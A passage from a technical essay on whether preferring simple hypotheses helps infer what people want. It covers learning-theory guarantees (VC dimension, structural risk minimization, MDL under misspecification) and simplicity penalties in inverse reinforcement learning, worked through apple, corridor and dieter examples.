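This guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen. In the language of pixels from the previous section, "red" takes 40 bits and "sweet" takes 500, so redness keeps its advantage of 2⁴⁶⁰ to 1 as long as every red apple is sweet. When the person passes over the first sour red apple, the vote predicts wrongly, and only then are the programs for redness eliminated. One such error in a lifetime of predictions matters very little to a spectator, but it may matter a great deal to a household that has sent its robot to buy a winter's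 supply of apples.

### Simplicity as a means to reliable prediction

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives a qualified defence of the view that such guarantees justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. In this defence, simplicity is a property of classes of hypotheses, not single ones. It is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way.

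The class of rules "the person accepts any apple with more than x grams of sugar" has a VC dimension of 1. The observer can choose x to make the rule accept or reject a single apple, but with two apples, no x accepts the less sweet one and rejects the sweeter one. Rules with two limits, "between x and y grams", have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four labellings of two apples, but with three apples they can't accept the least sweet and the sweetest while rejecting the middle one. In both cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this isn't always true. A sine wave of adjustable frequency has one parameter, but the class of such waves has an infinite VC dimension, because we can choose a set of points of any finite size so that every labelling of them is produced by some frequency.

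A class with a low VC dimension excludes most of the patterns that data could show. In a 2025 review of Occam's razor in science, Dubova and colleagues call this kind of simplicity "parsimony by constraints". According to the central theorem of the field, training errors reliably indicate true errors throughout a class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples the observer needs.

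Sterkenburg uses the theorem to argue that choosing a simple class of hypotheses is a necessary means to this kind of reliability, which gives a reason to choose one even without believing that the world is simple. But the argument doesn't depend on the hypotheses having short descriptions. Sterkenburg cites Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that any set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results. An observer who listed a thousand goals in advance, all involving comets and calendar dates, would have the same guarantee as one who listed a thousand ordinary goals.

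A small class may not contain any good hypothesis, and a class large enough to be sure of containing one, such as every goal that can be written as a program, has an infinite VC dimension. Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, divides the large class into a sequence of simpler subclasses and selects the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. The penalty is larger for subclasses with a higher VC dimension or a lower weight assigned in advance. When every subclass contains a single hypothesis, the penalty becomes the square-root term of the Occam bound. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate SRM by fitting polynomials to a handful of points. A polynomial of degree 10 fits the noise, one of degree 2 misses the shape of the data, and SRM selects degree 3.

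In a second paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument about means and ends to SRM. SRM guarantees that the necessary sample size depends on the hypothesis the learner competes with but not on the unknown source. If the class has an infinite VC dimension, a learner that takes the best-fitting hypothesis cannot have this guarantee. To get it, the learner has to give up some fit for simplicity.

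The philosopher John Norton objects that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject. On this view, preferring low-degree curves works when the processes behind the data happen to produce such curves. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022) offer some support by comparing SRM with plain best fit in two imaginary worlds. SRM has the better guarantee when the truth lies in the simpler class, but the worse one when it lies in the more complex class.

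Sterkenburg replies that the two outcomes are lopsided. Take 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is already in the 25th class, the SRM bound on the extra error is about half of what plain best fit on the largest class would give. If the best hypothesis appears only in the 100th class, the SRM bound is just a few per cent worse. The observer also learns something about which case they are in. A low training error in an early class is a good sign, while a high one, or a choice from far down the sequence, is a reason to start again with different classes. (The guarantee applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample, so using it to judge one particular result takes a further step of reasoning.)

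The reply defends trying simple goals first as a strategy. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, for whom a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Someone can follow this strategy without believing that the person's goal is simple, just as someone can look for lost keys under the street lamp first because looking there is quick. Sterkenburg says that the argument concerns only predictive accuracy and assumes a stable source of data.

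### No learner suits every world

Both structural risk minimization (SRM) and simply choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data are guaranteed to give a result close to the best hypothesis in a class, or sequence of classes, chosen beforehand. If the class contains only goals about colour, the result is only guaranteed to be close to the best goal about colour. Sterkenburg calls such guarantees model-relative.

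The no-free-lunch theorems show that no choice of learner can remove this dependence. The version in *Statistical Learning Theory* covers any learning algorithm that sees fewer than half of the possible cases. For each such algorithm, there is a world in which some rule is always right, yet the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a rule that is wrong at least 1/8 of the time.

An example with apples gives a sketch of a proof. Suppose there are 2m equally common kinds of apple, and a fair coin toss decides whether the person wants each kind. The learner sees m apples, perhaps with some kinds repeated. It can't infer anything about the unseen kinds from the ones it has seen, so on average it gets half of the unseen kinds wrong. At least half of all kinds are unseen, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one set of coin tosses must therefore give an average error of at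 least 1/4 over the possible samples. Since an error can't exceed 1, the probability of an error of 1/8 or more must be at least 1/7 for that set of tosses.

Choosing the shortest goal that fits is a learning algorithm too, so there are worlds in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used this to argue against the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have the lower true error. Domingos argued that for every domain where this claim is true, there is another where the opposite is true.

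The theorem leaves open whether simplicity is a good guide in our world. People don't choose which kinds of apple they want at random, and a learner that assumes their tastes depend on sugar, colour or price will usually do better than one that assumes nothing. But that assumption comes from knowledge about people and apples, which has to enter through the choice of classes or language. A guarantee that holds for every choice can't help an observer make the right one.

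### Goals that make the same predictions

Suppose the observer's class of goals includes both "red" and "sweet", and both fit all 10,000 choices recorded in the old orchard. When goals are described in pixels, the bound for rules that make no mistakes on the record limits the true error to 0.3% for "red" and 3.5% for "sweet". The limit for "red" is less than a tenth of the limit for "sweet", but that doesn't show that "red" is more likely to be the true goal.

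But the two goals predict the same pick for every pair of apples in the old orchard, so their true errors there are equal. A limit on one error is also a limit on the other, so the observer can use 0.3% for both. The 3.5% figure was only the tightest limit that one method of proof could give for a rule with a long description. In the language of chemistry, the limits are 2.1% for "red" and 0.4% for "sweet", and by the same reasoning 0.4% applies to both.

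The Occam bound gives short hypotheses only one advantage, lower prediction error, and that advantage disappears whenever two goals predict the same behaviour. More data of the same kind can't restore it, since a million choices would only make all four limits a hundred times smaller. The same applies to a reward function and its shaped versions. Yang and colleagues call such disagreements outside the familiar situations "invisible to the IID bound" (IID means independent and identically distributed).

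### When the situations change

After the dry summer, the apples no longer come from the same distribution. The bound on the error of "red" applied only to the old orchard, so it doesn't limit the rule's errors in the new one, where the rule could be wrong about every pair.

The shortest rule can be wrong even when the training data include every example up to a certain size. Yang and colleagues consider the task of recognising strings made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. The training data contain every string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings can be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the two blocks, so MDL may select the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

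They also prove a general result about such shortcuts. Suppose the right answer depends on only part of what the learner sees, as when a person cares about taste but the robot also sees colour. Suppose also that some rule that reads everything fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the relevant part. Then this shorter rule must give a wrong answer for at least one relevant part that occurred in training when given that part alone. Otherwise it would fit the data while reading only the relevant part, and it can't be shorter than itself.

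Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One network saw all of the earlier working, while another saw only the subproblem it was solving. In one of six set-ups, a number deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training. The full-view network got every new problem of the same kind right. When the researchers broke the link between that number and the answer, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it copied the number in 92.7% of cases. The restricted-view network still got 87.3% right. Across all six set-ups, the full-view network's accuracy after the change was between 0.3% and 14.7%. The full-view network had clearly learned the shortcut. But it is an interpretation to say it did so because the shortcut was simpler, since the experiment did not measure the length of either rule inside the network.

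Restricting what a robot can observe works when someone knows which information is irrelevant. A robot without colour vision could never conclude that a person wants red apples, which helps if the person wants sweet apples but hurts if they want red ones to paint.

The situations can also change because the learner acts on its conclusions, for example when a robot brings home only red apples. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Kevin Kelly has raised this objection to defences of Occam's razor based on learning theory.

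### How probable the simplest goal is

The Occam bound holds whatever the prior probabilities of the goals are. A Bayesian observer, who starts with a prior and updates it on the data, can calculate the probability that the simplest goal is the true one. Any such prior must favor simplicity to some extent. The probabilities of an endless list of goals can't add up to more than 1, so they must fall towards zero, and any goal with a sufficiently long description must be improbable. This doesn't determine how the probability of a short goal compares with that of a slightly longer one.

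Suppose each extra bit halves a goal's probability under a simplicity prior, one goal of minimum length fits the record perfectly, and the number of fitting goals grows by half with each extra bit, averaging 1.5^k at k bits above the minimum. All of these goals fit equally well, so the record doesn't change their relative probabilities. Relative to the simplest goal, those k bits longer have a combined weight of 1.5^k × 2^(−k) = 0.75^k. The total weight is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4, so the simplest goal has a probability of 1/4.

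| Bits above the minimum | Fitting goals (average) | Probability of each | Probability of all at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 6.3% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.02% | 1.4% |

The simplest fitting goal is more likely than any other single goal, but it is probably false. If the number of fitting goals grew by a factor of g with each additional bit of description length, the simplest would have probability 1 − g/2. This probability is one half if exactly one goal fits at every length (g = 1), and 5% if g is 1.9. The number cannot keep growing by a factor of 2 or more indefinitely, because of the Kraft inequality.

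A 25% probability that the simplest goal is the true one does not determine how likely that goal is to lead to the right choice. Many longer goals are the simplest one with an extra clause that never matters, so they lead to the same choices. Suppose the simplest goal is redness and a robot must choose between a sour red apple and a sweet green one. If every longer goal also favours the red apple, the robot can be sure of its choice without knowing the exact goal. But if the longer goals that favour red have a combined probability of 15% and those that favour green have 60%, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the green apple, even though the most likely single goal favours the red one. Solomonoff's weighted vote would correctly select the green apple, while a robot that commits itself to the shortest fitting goal would choose the red one.

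### When every hypothesis is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that at least one goal fits the record perfectly, which is rare with real people. The two-part MDL rule from the previous section handles imperfect fit by adding the bits needed to describe the hypothesis to the bits needed to describe its mistakes. The code for the mistakes treats them as random slips that are equally likely in every situation. If the person slips more often when tired or in a hurry, no hypothesis of the form "this goal plus random slips" is true, which statisticians call misspecification.

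In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford proved that the MDL rule can then go on choosing a worse hypothesis than the best one available, however much data it receives. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, calculated exactly how bad this can get. If the best hypothesis has a true error of L, the error of the MDL choice can approach, in the worst case,

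1 − 2^(−H(L)), where H(L) = −L log₂ L − (1 − L) log₂(1 − L)

H(L) is the number of bits per choice needed to record the mistakes. A best error of 2% can become 9.3%, and a best error of 10% can become 27.8%.

The proof uses one good hypothesis and an endless list of bad ones. Suppose the good one is wrong 10% of the time and the bad ones 25% of the time, with each hypothesis making its mistakes independently. After 10,000 choices, recording the good hypothesis's mistakes takes about 4,690 bits. But the list is so long that some bad hypothesis will have fitted every choice by luck, and recording its position in the list takes only about 4,150 bits. The MDL rule therefore picks this bad hypothesis, which gets 25% of new choices wrong. Doubling the data roughly doubles both totals, so the rule makes the same kind of mistake again.

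If the slips really are random, this eventually stops and the MDL choice approaches the lowest possible error, although there is no general limit on how long that takes.

A stronger preference for simplicity fixes this. Zhu and Srebro multiply the length of the hypothesis by a factor that grows with the data. A factor close to the square root of the number of choices, which roughly corresponds to SRM, brings the error down to that of the best hypothesis. With 10,000 choices, the factor is 100, which raises the lucky hypothesis's total to 415,000 bits. The good hypothesis's total rises by only about 330 bits, because its description is about 3 bits long. But if the factor is more than ten times the number of choices, the rule may select a short hypothesis that is hardly better than a coin toss, regardless of the data.

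Even with the right factor, when every hypothesis in the set is wrong, the rule only finds the one with the lowest prediction error. Suppose the person wants sweet apples but is usually in a hurry and takes whatever is nearest. "Wants nearby apples, with random slips" may then predict the choices better than "wants sweet apples, with random slips", and a longer record of hurried visits will make the observer more confident that the person wants nearby apples.

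## Sparsity and other simplicity penalties in reward inference

Researchers who infer rewards usually write a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state or for each feature of a state, such as the colour of an apple. They treat the function as simple if most of these numbers are zero, or if all are small, and penalise anything else. They seldom measure a reward function's length in bits.

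### Ng and Russell's linear program

Because the all-zero reward fits any behaviour, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for a reward that makes the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives, and they used a sparsity penalty to favour rewards that are zero in most states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates the method in a form that standard software can solve.

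The observer must know what the person does in every state and what each action leads to. Let R be a column of numbers with one reward per state, and let o be the observed action. Pₐ(s) lists the probability of each possible next state after action a in state s, and Pₐ stacks these lists into a table. If the person always takes the observed action, the total they can expect from each state is

v = R + γPₒv, which gives v = (I − γPₒ)⁻¹R

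where I is the identity matrix. The program chooses R to maximise

Σₛ min over a ≠ o of [Pₒ(s)v − Pₐ(s)v] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to Pₒv ≥ Pₐv for every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s.

Pₐ(s)v is the expected value of the state that action a leads to from s. The first term, the margin, is therefore the sum, over all states, of what the person would lose by taking the best alternative action once and then returning to their usual behaviour. ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the rewards, and λ sets how heavily each unit of that sum is penalised. The first constraint requires that the observed action is never worse than another. The second limits the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles both terms and the total could otherwise grow forever.

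*Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the penalty as favouring rewards of small magnitude, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as favouring rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The penalty does both, but only the second helps to identify a goal, since the overall size of a reward function is a choice of units. The penalty subtracts λ for each unit of reward, however small the reward already is, so a state keeps a non-zero reward only if each unit adds at least λ to the margin. As λ rises, more states drop to zero, and Zhu and colleagues derive the critical value above which the all-zero reward is optimal again. They suggest setting λ just below that value to get the simplest non-trivial reward.

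On a 16 × 16 grid with a known reward, the program recovered a reward whose cosine similarity with the true one was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the same action as the true policy in 94% of states.

In a second test, a simulated snake on a larger grid chased a single reward, which jumped to a new square whenever the snake reached it. No fixed reward explains these conflicting trips, so the original program can return only zeros. Zhu and colleagues divided the record at the 48 moments when the reward moved, which they took as known, and then found the right square every time. The true reward was as sparse as possible, with one non-zero square at a time, so the sparsity penalty should work in this kind of case. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes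 another remedy for inconsistent behaviour, which is to let the reward violate some of the constraints while penalising the violations.

### The painful corridor

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. A simplicity penalty can favor the wrong explanation.

Suppose a person is in a corridor of three squares that leads outside. A loud noise makes the corridor painful, so their true reward is −1 for every step they spend in it and 0 outside. On each square they can move forward or wait, and they always move forward. Once outside, they stay there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, we can compare the true reward with one that gives 1 outside and 0 in the corridor.

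| Place | True reward | Value | Reward for being outside | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First square | −1 | −2.71 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Second square | −1 | −1.9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Third square | −1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Outside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Waiting keeps the person on the same square, so the margin on each square is the value of the next place minus the value of the current one. These differences add up to 2.71 under both rewards. But the penalty is 3λ for the true reward and λ for the other, so the true reward scores lower for any positive λ. A longer corridor would widen the gap.

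We can also work out what the program returns. For any rewards that fit the behaviour, the total margin is

2.71 R(outside) − R(first) − 0.9 R(second) − 0.81 R(third)

If λ is between 1 and 2.71, only the reward outside adds more to the objective than its penalty subtracts, so the program places a single positive reward there. Above 2.71, it sets every reward to zero. Following the advice to set λ just below this critical value therefore leads to the conclusion that the person wants to be outside.

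So far this mistake is harmless, because the second reward is the true one plus 1 everywhere, and adding a constant doesn't change anyone's choices. But suppose the building's owners add a quiet room that opens off the first square. The room is painless, so its true reward is 0, the same as outside. The person steps into it and stays, for a total of −1 instead of −2.71. The inferred reward is also 0 in the room, but it is 0 in the corridor and 1 outside, so the observer predicts that the person will walk past. A robot that pushes the person's wheelchair using this reward will take them through two more squares of noise.

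If the constant had applied to the room as well, the room would have been worth 1 and the prediction would have been right, but the penalty prevents this. If the room had been there all along behind a locked door, no reward assigned to it would have increased the margin, so the program would have set its reward to zero. The penalty first moves the zero point from "no pain" to "in the corridor", and then gives zero to every place the record contains no evidence about. A smaller λ doesn't correct the prediction. Below 0.81, the program gives the corridor the lowest reward allowed and outside the highest, with the room halfway between, and still predicts that the person will walk past.

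### Maximum entropy and Bayesian priors

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies a different idea of simplicity. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, it starts from the features of whole paths, such as the number of red apples someone picks along the way. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the person's record. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. In a world without chance events, that distribution has the form

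p(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path))

where f(path) adds up the features along the path and w contains one weight for each feature. The weights define the reward, and the method picks those that make the record most probable.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) describes maximising entropy as a preference for simpler explanations. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it makes minimal commitments and avoids the bias that margin methods introduce. Both descriptions fit the distribution over paths, whose entropy the method maximises, but they don't apply to the reward in the same way. In the old orchard, where redness and sweetness always went together, weights of 2 for redness and 0 for sweetness give a red apple an 88% chance of being chosen over a green one. So do weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. All three pairs make the record equally probable, so the method provides no basis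 for choosing between them.

Penalizing the absolute values of the weights doesn't break the tie, because those values add up to 2 in each case. Penalizing the squares of the weights does, since the sums are 4, 4 and 2. The squared penalty favors the third description, in which the person likes redness and sweetness equally and would be indifferent between a sour red apple and a sweet green one. Nothing in the record suggests such a person, and the penalty favors this description only because squares add up to less when several features share the weight.

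Bayesian IRL makes the preference for simple rewards explicit in a prior over reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir multiply each reward function's prior probability by the probability of the person's recorded actions under it. They assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and α represents the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

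The observer can choose the prior to suit the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer has no information about the reward, which makes all rewards within some range equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior. The Laplacian density falls off as exp(−|r|/2σ), so its logarithm is a constant minus |r|/2σ, and summing over all states gives a penalty proportional to ‖R‖₁. They state as a theorem that Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the person acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy. On this reading, λ represents a belief about how rarely and how strongly people care about particular states, and that belief can be false.

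The choice of prior affects the result even when each candidate looks like a reasonable version of "most rewards are small". A Gaussian prior corresponds to a penalty on squared rewards. In the corridor program, this penalty gives all four places a non-zero reward, in the proportions −1, −0.9 and −0.81 for the three corridor squares and 2.71 for outside. The person now seems to dislike the corridor and like being outside, whereas the absolute-value penalty on the same data suggested only that they like being outside. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses a least-squares criterion to single out one reward. This gives the estimator a definite target despite the ambiguity, but that target may not be the true reward.

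Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used a uniform prior and averaged the probable rewards instead of choosing the most probable one. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. However, they drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution, so hardly any were zero, and their simulated people didn't act quite optimally. The test shows what can happen when the assumptions behind the sparsity penalty are false, but it can't separate the effect of the prior from the other differences.

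They also simulated adventure games in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. (For instance, whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player has the treasure.) A prior that included this knowledge did significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

In the corridor example, a full Bayesian answer also preserves the uncertainty about the quiet room. The record contains no information about the room, so under a uniform prior every value for it remains as likely as before. The average is still zero, but an observer who looks at the whole distribution can see that the room might be worth as much as being outside, and might ask about it.

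### Few changes and few features

Sparsity can also describe how a reward changes over time, rather than how many rewards are zero. Shehab and colleagues consider a person whose reward changes, for example someone who explores, becomes thirsty and goes for water, and later heads home. A changing reward makes the ambiguity worse, because the observer can assign any value to each state at each moment and still find a reward that fits. They therefore assume either that the true reward changes only a few times, or that it is always a weighted mixture of a small number of features, which the observer doesn't need to know in advance.

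Under the first assumption, they look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as some constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in a reasonable computing time. They assume that the true reward also has the smallest number of changes, and their theorem doesn't establish this.

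They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with ten random rewards, each of which changed five times in 50 steps. With exact knowledge of the policy, it found all five changes. It also found all five from 8 million recorded runs, but fewer on average from smaller samples.

| Recorded runs | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true intervals (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
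| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Choosing a simpler reward when data are scarce makes sense for prediction, as the minimum description length rule also implies. But an observer with 200,000 runs who took the result literally would believe that the person had changed their mind roughly once.

For the second assumption, they arrange the rewards in a table with one column for each moment. If a few features generate all the rewards, the table has low rank, so every column is a mixture of a few basic ones. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, which substitutes for rank just as the sum of absolute values substitutes for the number of non-zero entries. They generated data from two features, being at home and being at the water, and the method recovered both.

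They then moved the inferred rewards to two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares where the agent often got stuck. The score was the average log-likelihood of the correct behaviour, so values closer to zero are better. On the grid with barriers, the true reward scored −1.250, their inferred reward scored −1.252, and two older methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. Reusing the old policy scored −1.285, which was better than either older method. On the sticky grid, the true reward scored −1.222 and their inferred reward scored −1.244, again better than both older methods. These are good results, but the true reward did consist of two features, and the experiments don't include one that breaks the assumption.

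### Reward machines

Some goals depend on what has already happened. If a guard has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in that order, where he wants to go next depends on which rooms he has already visited, not just on where he is. A reward machine represents such a goal as a small diagram whose nodes stand for stages of the task. Events such as entering room B move the machine from one node to another, and the reward depends on the current node and the event. The number of nodes is a natural measure of complexity.

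*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer the machine without seeing its nodes or rewards. If the guard acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, then uses a logic solver to look for a machine that separates every pair, trying one node, then two, and so on until it finds one.

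They prove that this smallest machine leads to the same behaviour as the true one in the given environment, after histories of any length. This requires the observer to know an upper limit u on the number of nodes in the true machine, and the policy for all histories of up to |S|u² events, where |S| is the number of states. The number |S|u² comes from running two candidate machines side by side in the same environment, which gives at most |S|u² combinations of a state and a node from each machine. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leads to the same final combination. So if the machines ever disagree, they disagree after some history within the limit.

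For a guard on 16 squares with at most four nodes, the limit is 256 events, although histories of six events were enough in the experiment. If the number of nodes were unlimited, no record would be long enough, because a machine with enough nodes can count past the end of any record and then change its goal, like the person who wants red apples only until the end of next year. The theorem excludes such goals because the observer has already ruled out large machines.

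Even within the limit, the smallest machine can differ from the true one. In an experiment by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a bad arrangement d. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing after that. The true machine had four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. After either outcome, the robot's actions could no longer affect its reward, so it acted at random. More than 1,000 machines fitted the robot's behaviour when four nodes were allowed, but only one did when the limit was three, not counting versions with the nodes renamed. That machine reproduces the behaviour in this environment, but it is smaller because it drops the distinction between success and failure, which mattered to the robot's designers.

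### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common way to simplify a reward is to restrict what it can depend on. In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial IRL, which aims to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. The version designed for such changes often uses a reward that depends only on the state. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the method to work on potential shaping and to adversarial imitation, in which one network imitates an expert and another tries to distinguish the imitator from the expert.

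In the corridor, for example, a reward of 1 for every step east explains why the person walks towards an exit at the east end. If the owners move the exit to the west end, a person following this reward would still walk east. A reward that depends only on the state can favour places but not directions. One such reward, for being outside, would lead the person to the new exit.

This restriction rules out rewards that have absorbed the old dynamics, but it doesn't help with the quiet room, because the pain in the corridor and the pleasure of being outside are both rewards for states. It also produces errors if people care about actions themselves, for example because walking is tiring. In the transfer tests above, both older methods used rewards that depended only on the state and did worse than the mixture of two features. However, one of them also assumed that the reward never changed, and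 the other learned from fewer demonstrations.

### Simplifying a reward so that people can read it

Simplicity can also make a learned reward function easier for people to check, even when it is no evidence of the true goal. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, take a learned reward function and search its shaped versions, which all lead to the same optimal behaviour whatever the dynamics, for the one that is easiest to read. One measure of readability is the average absolute reward, which is low for sparse rewards. Another is how much the reward fluctuates from one step to the next.

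On a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with several kinds of shaping, including random numbers, and their method recovered something close to the original. The results were worse for learned rewards. After simplification, a reward learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours still looked very noisy, and one learned by adversarial IRL differed even more from the true reward. Since shaping couldn't remove the differences, they concluded that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one. This finding was useful, but it relied on knowing that the true reward was simple.

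A readable reward may still mislead, as the orchard example from the first section shows. In that example, the person chose between a green apple at the gate and a red one at the tree. Setting the potentials to 6 at the gate and about 6.67 at the tree gives the equivalent reward with the smallest sum of absolute values over these four steps.

| Step | Original reward | Smallest equivalent reward |
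|---|---|---|
| Gate to tree | 0 | 0 |
| Tree to home, with a red apple | 10 | 3.33 |
| Tree to home, empty-handed | 0 | −6.67 |
| Gate to home, with a green apple | 6 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 16 | 10 |

Both columns lead to the same choices as long as the discount factor stays the same. But someone reading the second as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the person doesn't care about green apples and hates to leave the tree with nothing. Jenner and Gleave don't recommend reading it that way. They suggest producing several simplified versions, one for each measure of readability, and letting the user choose. This makes sense for a display meant only to help people notice mistakes, but it wouldn't if the simplest version were supposed to be the true one.

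### When the sparsest reward is the true one

The corridor program failed because it had one number for each place, so the true reward needed three non-zero numbers. Suppose we describe places by features instead, and one feature is "painful", which is 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The true reward is then a single weight of −1. If the other features are irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls, the penalty can select this weight. The result also carries over to the quiet room, where "painful" is 0, as it is outside.

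If we add the feature "outside", the true reward loses its advantage. A weight of −1 on "painful" and a weight of 1 on "outside" both produce a margin of 2.71 with a penalty of λ, and both rewards are as sparse as possible. If we measured pain on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of −0.1 would have the same effect with a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty would favor "painful". Measuring "outside" on the larger scale instead would reverse the result. Analysts often rescale features to a common range to avoid this problem, but rescaling is also a choice of language, like the choice between pixels and chemistry.

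Sparsity therefore recovers the true reward only when few of the chosen features matter to the person and the record rules out every other equally sparse reward. The snake's single square met both conditions, and so did the reward with five changes once there was enough data. In the corridor, an observer using both features would need to see what the person does when the door to a quiet room is open.

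## When the observed person is not fully rational

Someone on a diet eats salad at lunch and walks past the bakery on the way home, but eats cake from the fridge on nine evenings out of ten. Most people would say this dieter wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation. Maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL can't reach that conclusion, because they assume that people take better actions more often than worse ones. If the probability of an action is proportional to exp(reward), the dieter must value eating the cake about ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more than leaving it. More observations of the same behavior would only make this estimate more precise.

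To avoid the mistake, an observer has to infer from one record both what the person wants and how those wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a preference for short descriptions couldn't separate the two. They proved most steps of the argument, but the last one is a conjecture, and there are good objections to it.

### Any reward fits any policy

In their model, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. It stands for all of the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. A fully rational planner returns the best policy for whatever reward it receives. The dieter's planner might do the same, except that it returns "eat it" whenever there is cake within reach after eight in the evening. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

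p(R) = π

The observer in this model already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. One such planner ignores the reward it receives and always returns π. A dieter's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that the dieter wants to be thin, to be fat, or to do something unrelated to their weight.

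The same gap appears in a Bayesian calculation. The probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Suppose that people who want to lose weight eat the cake with probability 0.9 if they are weak-willed and 0.05 if they are strong-willed, while people who simply want cake eat it with probability 0.95. If 80% of people are weak-willed, someone who wants to lose weight eats the cake with probability 0.73, so seeing them eat it is hardly evidence of anything. If only 10% are weak-willed, the probability is 0.135, and eating the cake is seven times as likely for someone who simply wants it. Behaviour can't tell us the share of weak-willed people, because we can't count someone as weak-willed without knowing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David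 Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

A robot that wants to help might still hope to find a safe course of action that is acceptable under every possible reward. A theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted, shows that there isn't one. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the difference between the best achievable total and the total that the policy earns. For any policy π that the robot follows,

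max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

so there is always some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

To see why, let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap M. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst policy for R becomes the best one for −R, and any policy that earned a total of v now earns −v. A policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. For example, suppose the robot must serve either cake or salad, and the dieter values one at 1 and the other at −1. A robot that always serves cake has a regret of 2 if the dieter wants salad. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no other method has a lower worst-case expected regret.

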